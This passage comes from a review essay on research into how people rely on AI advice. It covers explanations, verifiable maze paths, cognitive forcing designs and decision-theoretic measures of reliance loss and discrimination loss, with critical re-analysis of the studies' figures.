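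Explanations of either kind also raised people's accuracy, from 68% when they saw only the AI's answer to 74%. Bansal and colleagues had questioned this sort of benefit. People working alone scored 46%, far below the AI. Only 19 participants saw the advice without an explanation or any sign of the AI's confidence.

### Fairness charts in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of benefit. In the experiment, 48 Americans without legal training decided whether to grant parole. The cases came from real Florida arrest records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history and reoffending. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased,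 against which ethnic group, and which features contributed to the bias.

The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between men and women narrowed similarly. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60%. Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the charts and 57% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

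The result does not contradict Bansal and colleagues, because people in this study had no way to tell good advice from bad. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts came from random numbers. If the charts helped, they did so by making people more careful about race rather than better at spotting errors.

Random error also inflates the measure of bias. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so random errors cannot cancel out across people, and these errors are larger when there are fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points when judging four candidates from each group, about 20 with eight from each group, and about 14 with sixteen. These figures are close to the reported gaps, so the apparent improvement could come entirely from some conditions having more cases. Daish and colleagues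 ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the similarity is hard to dismiss. The share of parole denials that were correct did rise, from 45% alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with the charts. However, that measure is also unstable when a participant has only eight cases and may deny parole in two or three of them. An experiment with equal numbers of cases could settle the question.

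### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted words are a crude form of explanation, and a modern language model can give reasons that a person might weigh. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, by asking 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The model had assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Depending on the group, people also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. Each person judged 16 cars, and the combined verdict was right for 75% of them.

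| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The first and last rows fit the formula given earlier. The rate of following right advice rose by 9.6 points, which adds 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points to the score. The rate of rejecting wrong advice fell by 8.4 points, which subtracts 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1, leaving a net gain of 5.1 points. People gave more correct answers because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, but they also accepted more of its errors. Even the best group scored 8 points below the AI alone.

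Explanations by themselves look a little better than the separate verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Pooled over both displays, explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%, down from 40.0%), but that drop could be due to chance. The experiment found no clear difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

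Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, because conflict might prompt people to look more closely. Seeing the verdicts conflict had no effect, but seeing them agree made people follow right advice more often (80% instead of 71%) and reject wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, but participants got no feedback, so they couldn't know this. In other systems, agreement may well indicate that the answer is right, but it is weaker evidence when both verdicts come from the same model, as they did here, and may share its mistakes.

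Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations had much the same effect with factual questions. They prepared answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, and attributed them to an invented model called Theta. Each of the 308 participants saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations and with and without clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. The hopeful view had predicted this pattern for explanations.

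People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this is weak, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers also did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Showing people arguments for both answers has had mixed results with language models too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple ways for people to check a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. None had an overall advantage, but in one of their two studies, arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, much as the second explanation had on beer reviews.

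Sources, contradictions, opposing arguments and the photographs of similar meals all gave people something to check the AI's answer against. A highlighted phrase or a one-sided argument mostly repeats the AI's case. Whether people do check, for example by opening a source, probably also depends on how much work it takes.

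## When people check the AI's answer: mazes and forced reflection

Checking an AI's answer takes effort and helps only when it uncovers an error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort against the benefit, and that this explains why explanations had done little to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. Someone answering a law-school question, for example, may need about as much effort to assess the AI's argument as to work out the answer. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance where they made checking an answer much easier than working it out, and tested this in five studies with 731 people in total.

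### Finding the way out

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. Mazes need no expertise, and researchers can make them harder by making them larger. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also highlighted its path to that exit. This path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong, and never when it was right. Participants were told whether their practice answers were right but got no feedback in the main test.

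Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every wrong suggestion that a person accepted as overreliance, whether or not that person would have done better alone.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion with or without a highlighted path | Path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with highlights in medium and hard mazes |
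| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the break in the path was | Less overreliance when the break was more obvious, down to 0% |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | Price of getting an explanation | People gave up more pay for it in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for directions |

In the first study, people who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted many more of its errors in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people can solve quickly anyway. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. The researchers had expected it to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but the reduction there was smaller and may have been due to chance. Their estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, someone who would otherwise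 accept half of the AI's errors in hard mazes would accept about 15% (plausible range 6% to 29%) with the path highlighted.

The second study comes closest to isolating the effect of effort. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contain the same information as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace every step on the maze. People accepted more errors with directions than with highlights, and about as many as people who got no explanation. If explanations persuaded people just by being there, the directions should have increased overreliance compared with no explanation. The study's weakness is that it didn't randomly assign people to these groups. The researchers recruited the directions group later and compared it with participants from the first study.

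The third study made the AI's errors easier to see. One version ended the path where it hit a wall, and another turned the path blue from that point on. The 15 people who saw the blue version each received three wrong suggestions, and none of them accepted any. Those 45 opportunities are too few to rule out a true acceptance rate of about 6%. In practice, software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could also withhold the suggestion.

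In the fourth study, paying people fifty times as much helped, but less than highlighting the path did. In the fifth, people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower reward to find the point where people were indifferent between the two. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) per maze for highlights than for written directions.

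### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this weighing of costs and benefits in words. In a simple mathematical version, a person checks when

*p* × *r* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *r* is the chance that checking then leads to the right answer, *V* is the value of being right, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *V*. Whether a person checks depends on their rough impressions of these quantities.

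Suppose a correct maze pays 50 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking corrects 90% of its errors. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. If tracing a highlighted path, and occasionally having to solve the maze after finding a break, feels like 4 cents' worth of work, the person will check. If following written directions feels like 12 cents' worth, the person will accept the AI's suggestion without checking. If a correct maze pays only 1 cent, the expected gain falls to 0.18 cents, and even tracing the path isn't worth the effort.

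Participants in the first three studies got a flat fee, yet many caught errors, so *V* must include more than money. Some said they enjoyed the mazes. Such motives make the account hard to refute, because a researcher who gets an unexpected result can always suppose that the effort or the value differed from what they had assumed. The fifth study helps by separately measuring how much people valued the explanations.

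Before turning to mazes, the researchers registered similar predictions for two experiments that used questions about Wikipedia passages. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. Highlights marked the AI's answer in the text. The effect did not look large, so they stopped both experiments early and did not report the figures. They later argued that five paragraphs had not been hard enough, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. That is plausible, but it means the support for the account came from mazes, after disappointing results on a more realistic task.

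The inequality also suggests that people will check less as AI gets better. Suppose the AI in the example improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time. The expected gain from checking falls to 0.9 cents, so the person stops checking. The pair then gets 2% of the mazes wrong, the same share as before the improvement, when the person checked but missed a tenth of the AI's errors. The maze studies did not test this, since the AI's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

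Newer evidence on rewards and time pressure only partly fits the account. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with AI assistance, reports that in work by Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback for each answer raised the rate at which people overrode a faulty AI from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even so, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was faulty than when it was accurate. Time pressure should make checking harder, but in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, it did not make automation bias more frequent. The bias appeared in only about 7% of cases, which may be too few to reveal a change, and it seemed more severe when time was short.

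### A path and a highlighted word

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a more general argument about why explanations so rarely produce synergy, which runs roughly as follows.

1. An explanation helps a person and an AI do better than either alone only so far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer.
2. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which does not let the person verify it.
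3. Most decision tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.
4. Explanations will therefore rarely produce synergy.

The argument for the first premise is that people who cannot verify an answer can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it. A highlighted path through a maze lets them check the answer themselves. If the path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, however the AI found it. Fok and Weld compare this to a family of computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour.

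Their counterexample is a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks convincing because the highlighted words are positive. To find out that the answer is wrong, the reader has to read the rest of the review, which is the original task.

Highlighting can work well in other tasks, when the highlighted words are enough to settle the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader can accept the answer at once.

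To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, and all five showed synergy. Among the other 24 results, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, showed synergy that also appeared without the explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the outcomes were known. They also count the maze experiments as showing synergy, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had no group that did the main test without AI.

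An explanation can sometimes expose a bad answer even if it can't verify a good one. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld agree but expect such cases to be uncommon, because an AI can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case rejecting the answer is a mistake. The maze studies left out this case, since a broken path always came with a wrong exit. A real system might sometimes show a broken path to the right exit, which would mislead anyone who had learned to reject broken paths.

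Fok and Weld's argument is about individual decisions. They accept that explanations that accurately reflect a model's reasoning may help people learn, over many cases, what the model can and cannot do.

### When checking is as hard as solving

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. The AI chooses an exit and draws a path to it. A person can trace the path to confirm that it is open, but has to search for routes to the other two exits to check that neither is shorter. They predict that this explanation would not produce synergy.

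They expect synergy to return if the AI draws the shortest path to each of the three exits. That seems too optimistic. A person could easily compare the three lines and notice if the AI had chosen the wrong one, but couldn't tell from the drawing whether the AI had missed a shorter route to one of the exits.

Both predictions were conjectures, but a later study used a related task. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest paths through networks, and in a second experiment 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), showing the complete solution worked even better. Explanations may therefore help even when checking is still laborious, which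 fits Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

In many real decisions, the answer can't be checked when the decision is made. A loan officer may receive two identical applications with the same AI recommendation, and later one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the officer was right to follow the AI in one case and overrelied on it in the other, although the officer had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what they knew. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case when the AI turns out to be wrong.

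### Making people think before they accept advice

People may not check an AI's answer even when checking is easy. Cognitive forcing tries to change this with interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. In the first, people answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, the suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds. In the third, people had to click a button to see it.

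The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could notice the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph.

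| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. It did not improve overall accuracy, because people also used right advice less. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The formula in the previous section then gives a net gain of about 1 point (0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5). The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

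Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves little by not thinking about the meal. But their account doesn't easily explain why so few people corrected the AI's mistakes. Comparing a short list with a photograph takes little work, and about half the people without AI found the right ingredient, yet only 8% did when the AI immediately showed them a wrong one. Perhaps they had too little reason to check, since the only reward for accuracy was a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

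People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them less on average, but these differences were small and not statistically significant. The evidence that liking conflicts with performance is mainly correlational, in that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that cognitive forcing mostly helped those with high need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people gave the whole correct answer 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%, while the others' increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved significantly at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points, so the unequal benefit is less certain than the conclusion suggests. People with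 high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler ones.

### Later tests and the risk of clinging

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods did worst among people with low need for cognition, which supports the concern about unequal benefits. The task may also have mattered, because a person who stops to think about a meal can look at the photograph again, while someone assessing a patient has nothing on the screen that can confirm whether the patient will become violent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that some studies have found more automation bias with cognitive forcing.

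The form of the reflection matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, but people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Combining the two seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have done harm.

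Asking people to answer first may also make them cling to their answer when they should change it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. If answering first had only made them better at checking, they should have rejected more wrong advice but not more right advice. However, the radiologists who saw the AI's answer first may have accepted it too readily, so lower agreement alone does not prove that the others clung to their own answers.

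Clinging to one's own answer does more harm when the AI is more accurate, because more of the rejected advice is right. A delay, or a question about assumptions, makes people think without committing them to an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes going further, with systems that help people weigh their own hypotheses and don't recommend an answer.

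## Three experiments measured against an ideal decision-maker

The moderator in the invented hotel example would have scored 93 with perfectly appropriate reliance, but that requires some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the reviews don't help with this, and the moderator has only the two answers to go by. The AI is right in 23 of their 31 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 85. The moderator would then accept all 15 of the AI's wrong answers. A researcher who measured overreliance by counting accepted errors would give this moderator the worst possible rating, even though the moderator could not have done better.

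The count can also suggest the wrong remedy. The moderator in the original example scored 80 and would have done better by following the AI more often. Yet 12 of the moderator's 20 mistakes count as accepting wrong advice (5 bad switches, plus 7 reviews that the moderator and the AI both got wrong from the start), and only 8 count as rejecting right advice, which suggests that the moderator relied on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published research. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, yet most of their errors are classified as accepting bad advice.

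Many researchers still count this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten treated any accepted wrong answer as overreliance. Another ten considered only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right. This second method leaves out the moderator's 7 shared errors, but it still judges each choice by how it turned out.

### Two kinds of loss

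Guo and colleagues turn Fok and Weld's standard of judging people by what they knew at the time into a calculation. They treat the decision-maker as someone who has to choose between their own first answer and the AI's.

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Half are short reviews, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and half are long reviews, where it is right 30% of the time. The person follows the AI in 70 cases, 45 short reviews and 25 long ones. Guo and colleagues would compare four scores.

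| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (*R*∅) | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 60 |
| Rational benchmark (*R*) | The best expected score for someone who uses all the information in each case | 80 |
| Benchmark at the person's own reliance level (*R*ᵐ) | The best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does | 72 |
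| Observed score (*B*) | What the person scored | 66 |

Always following the AI gives 45 right answers on short reviews and 15 on long ones, a total of 60. An ideal decision-maker follows it only on short reviews and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Someone who has to follow it 70 times does best by following it on all 50 short reviews and 20 long ones, which gives 45 + 6 + 21 = 72. The person in the example also followed it 70 times, but on more of the long reviews, and scored 66.

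The difference between the baseline and the rational benchmark, here 20 points, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of this possible gain:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*∅) = 8/20 = 40%

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*∅) = 6/20 = 30%

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The remaining 30% is the 6 points by which this person beat the AI, so the example shows synergy despite both losses. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones, and being more careful would not have prevented those errors.

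With a reliance loss of 40%, the person would gain 8 points by trusting the AI less only if they ignored its advice in exactly the right 20 cases. If they cut back from 70 cases to the ideal 50 by dropping advice at random, their score would fall from 66 to about 59, because the AI is right more often than they are. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

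The percentages can also make a trivial problem look serious. If the AI were right on 48% of the long reviews instead of 30%, the possible gain would shrink to 2 points. Following the AI 70 times would still produce a reliance loss of 40%, but that would be less than one point.

### How much the ideal decision-maker knows

In the example, anyone can learn the AI's record on short and long reviews. Real reviews and exam questions differ in many ways, so researchers must decide what an ideal decision-maker could have learned about each one. Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmark in two ways. The high estimate treats the recorded data as the whole truth, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the right answer in every case. The low estimate sorts similar cases into groups, works out how often the AI and the person are right in each group, and checks the result on held-out data.

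Guo and colleagues base their main results on the high estimate, which brings back much of the hindsight they object to. Applied to the 100 disagreements, it would raise the benchmark from 80 to 100 and the benchmark at the person's own reliance level from 72 to 90. Reliance loss would fall from 40% to 25% and discrimination loss would rise from 30% to 60%, even though the person's decisions were the same. Guo and colleagues report that the low estimate led to the same conclusions in all three experiments they re-analysed, and the case for those conclusions depends heavily on that check.

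### Hotel reviews, law questions and re-arrests

The first experiment is the hotel-review study from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), in which people scored 51% alone and the AI scored 87%. Guo and colleagues found that an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than the AI, because people's own answers could do little to correct its errors. The experiment therefore had almost no room for synergy. Participants also followed the AI so rarely that they would have scored below it even if they had picked the best cases in which to follow it. Reliance loss was therefore larger than the entire possible gain over the AI alone.

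Telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words in the review. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize when the AI's judgment was better than their own. This explanation is hard to accept because participants saw the same figure beside every review, so they could not use it to identify which answers to doubt.

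The second re-analysis covers the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues, on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Every group with AI advice beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance, and Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have. However, nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and very little from following it too often. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

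If that is right, warning people to trust the AI less would have helped little. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where an AI tends to succeed and fail. Cabrera and colleagues had tried warnings about such patterns, which helped people identify woodpeckers but not judge hotel reviews.

Another weakness of the law-school result is that it may overstate how much participants relied on the AI. Participants did not record an answer before they saw the AI's, so Guo and colleagues had to represent each person's first answer as a draw from the answers people give to the same question. Someone who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway could therefore count as having switched to it.

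In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and another answered first and revised after seeing the prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction at once, so the group that answered first had done better relative to what was possible. That group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This would mean that answering first helps people follow the AI about as often as they should, but doesn't help them choose the right cases. The finding needs confirmation, because Guo and colleagues seem to report the opposite for reliance loss when they repeat the analysis with the low estimate in the appendix,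 though they say their conclusions hold.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving a probability of re-arrest than a yes-or-no answer. At least some of that difference comes from the scoring, which subtracts the squared error from 1. Someone who is rightly 60% sure can expect 0.76 points for saying "60%" but only 0.60 for saying "yes". A fairer comparison is between people's own predictions with and without the AI's help. With help, their probabilities scored better, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same.

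### Explanations for someone who needs none

Most of the explanations in these experiments would not help an ideal decision-maker. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for any explanation that software computes from the case and the model's answer. An ideal decision-maker who has both could compute the explanation too, so showing it does not raise the best possible score.

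The same reasoning applies to the AI's advice. If the person can see everything the model used, an ideal reasoner could work out whatever the advice implies from the case alone, so the advice adds nothing either. The proof therefore shows that advice and explanations of this kind can help only if people miss some of the information in front of them.

An explanation can help people find what they missed. A highlighted path through a maze gives an ideal reasoner no new information, but it helped participants reject wrong exits. An explanation can also add a fact from outside the case, such as that the hotel has no rooftop pool. The proof does not cover explanations of this kind, which could help even an ideal reasoner.

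Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose three measurements. Researchers first estimate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by using all the information in each case. They then estimate how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided. Last, they test whether an explanation improves people's actual decisions. The first two measurements can show that an explanation has little chance of helping before researchers run a full experiment.

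They applied this to the hotel reviews and to the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to people's accuracy, compared with showing the AI's advice without it.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews: highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews: similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
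| Hotel reviews: randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews: four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 across all four |
| Beer reviews: four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 across all four |

In the beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted the disappointing result. On hotel reviews, people judged poorly by themselves and had much more to gain.

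But random highlighting also raised accuracy by 7 points, even though it contained no information about which reviews were fake. It probably made people more willing to follow an AI that was right 87% of the time. Most of the benefit of the genuine highlights may have come from the same effect.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify an answer. A note that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't help someone verify its answer, but it could lead them to use their own knowledge instead. This is a fair objection to the word "only", but it doesn't account for Fok and Weld's observation that explanations rarely produced synergy in experiments where people could not check the answer.

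### Measuring what people have missed

To design a better explanation, one would want to know what people overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, start from the idea that any information people use will show up in their decisions. They estimate the best score that someone could reach by knowing only those decisions, then the best score with an extra piece of information added. The difference is the value of what people have missed:

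value of the missing information = *R*(decisions and new information) − *R*(decisions alone)

In the hotel example, someone who knew only the moderator's answers could score 70, and someone who knew the AI's answers too could score 85. The AI's answers are therefore worth 15 points to the moderator. The moderator's answers are worth nothing to someone who already has the AI's, because the best policy with both is still to follow the AI. That would change only if something in the reviews showed when the moderator was the better judge. (This assumes that both are equally accurate on fake and genuine reviews.)

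With real data, the researchers train one model to predict the truth from people's decisions and another to predict it from those decisions plus the extra information. They applied this method to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. People's judgments with the AI's help contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have contained if people had copied the AI. People also underused flickering faces, a sign that would have added more to their judgments than to the AI's predictions.

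The researchers then tested whether such measurements could improve decisions. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their guesses using an AI's estimate. They labelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales so participants could barely interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

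Some participants saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. Others also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI information that people lacked. With the better-informed AI, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points among those who saw the highlights, 5.9 among those who saw only the feature weights, and 6.0 among those who saw no explanation.

The evidence that people gain more from a better-informed AI is weaker. Averaged over all displays, the better-informed AI reduced errors by 6.2 points and the less informed one by 6.0. With the highlights, the less informed AI reduced errors by only 5.3 points. If the groups were of equal size, its average reduction under the other two displays must have been about 6.3 points, slightly more than the better-informed AI's under the same displays. Extra information seems to have helped only when the display highlighted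 it, and the researchers had designed the task so that there would be something to highlight.

### What participants need to know

An ideal decision-maker needs to know how often each outcome occurs, how far to trust the AI, and what counts as a good score, but participants often don't know these things. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers cannot call people biased unless they gave those people enough information to work out the best decision in principle.

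One of their examples is an imaginary study of flight booking. An AI predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how common delays are. To simplify, suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is 80% likely to happen, and people should turn the flight down. If only 5% are late, the chance is 17%, and they should book anyway. Participants can't tell which case they are in, so it would be unfair for a researcher to accuse them of following the AI too much.

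Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI advice from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced uncertain cases with a right answer, and researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, researchers scored answers by one rule and paid participants by another. Someone paid a flat fee, for example, is given no reason to treat a missed delay as worse than a needless refusal.

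When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for which step went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible mistakes: starting with the wrong idea of how common an outcome is, misreading the display, drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and choosing the wrong action given that conclusion.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show that one interface leads to more correct answers than another, even if participants knew little. Their criticism also leaves intact the finding that teams score below the better of the person and the AI, because that finding compares scores, not how well people reasoned. The criticism does weaken the inference from a low score to a diagnosis such as overreliance. One could reply that doctors and loan officers rarely get such complete information either. Hullman and colleagues would answer that people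 at work have their own goals and experience, which an unfamiliar task in an experiment does not supply.

### When the doctor and the AI have different jobs

All these measures of reliance assume that the person and the AI answer the same question, but in medicine they often don't. An AI might estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, while the doctor has to choose a treatment. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who study clinical AI focus too much on whether doctors accept the AI's output.

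A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it and do something else. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might prompt a test that helps the patient, but researchers who recorded only the diagnosis would count the doctor as misled. Doctors also use explanations to justify decisions to colleagues or to talk with patients. An AI that does well as a second opinion in an experiment may be useless in a hospital where its advice appears after the doctor has placed the order. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but also to test AI within the doctor's wider work and measure what the doctor is trying to achieve.

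In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu argue that people think about broad questions, such as whether someone is creditworthy or likely to reoffend, while models predict narrow outcomes. Re-arrest, for instance, is only a rough sign of reoffending, since the police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people. A judge who departs from a re-arrest prediction may seem to be ignoring good advice when they are answering a different question.

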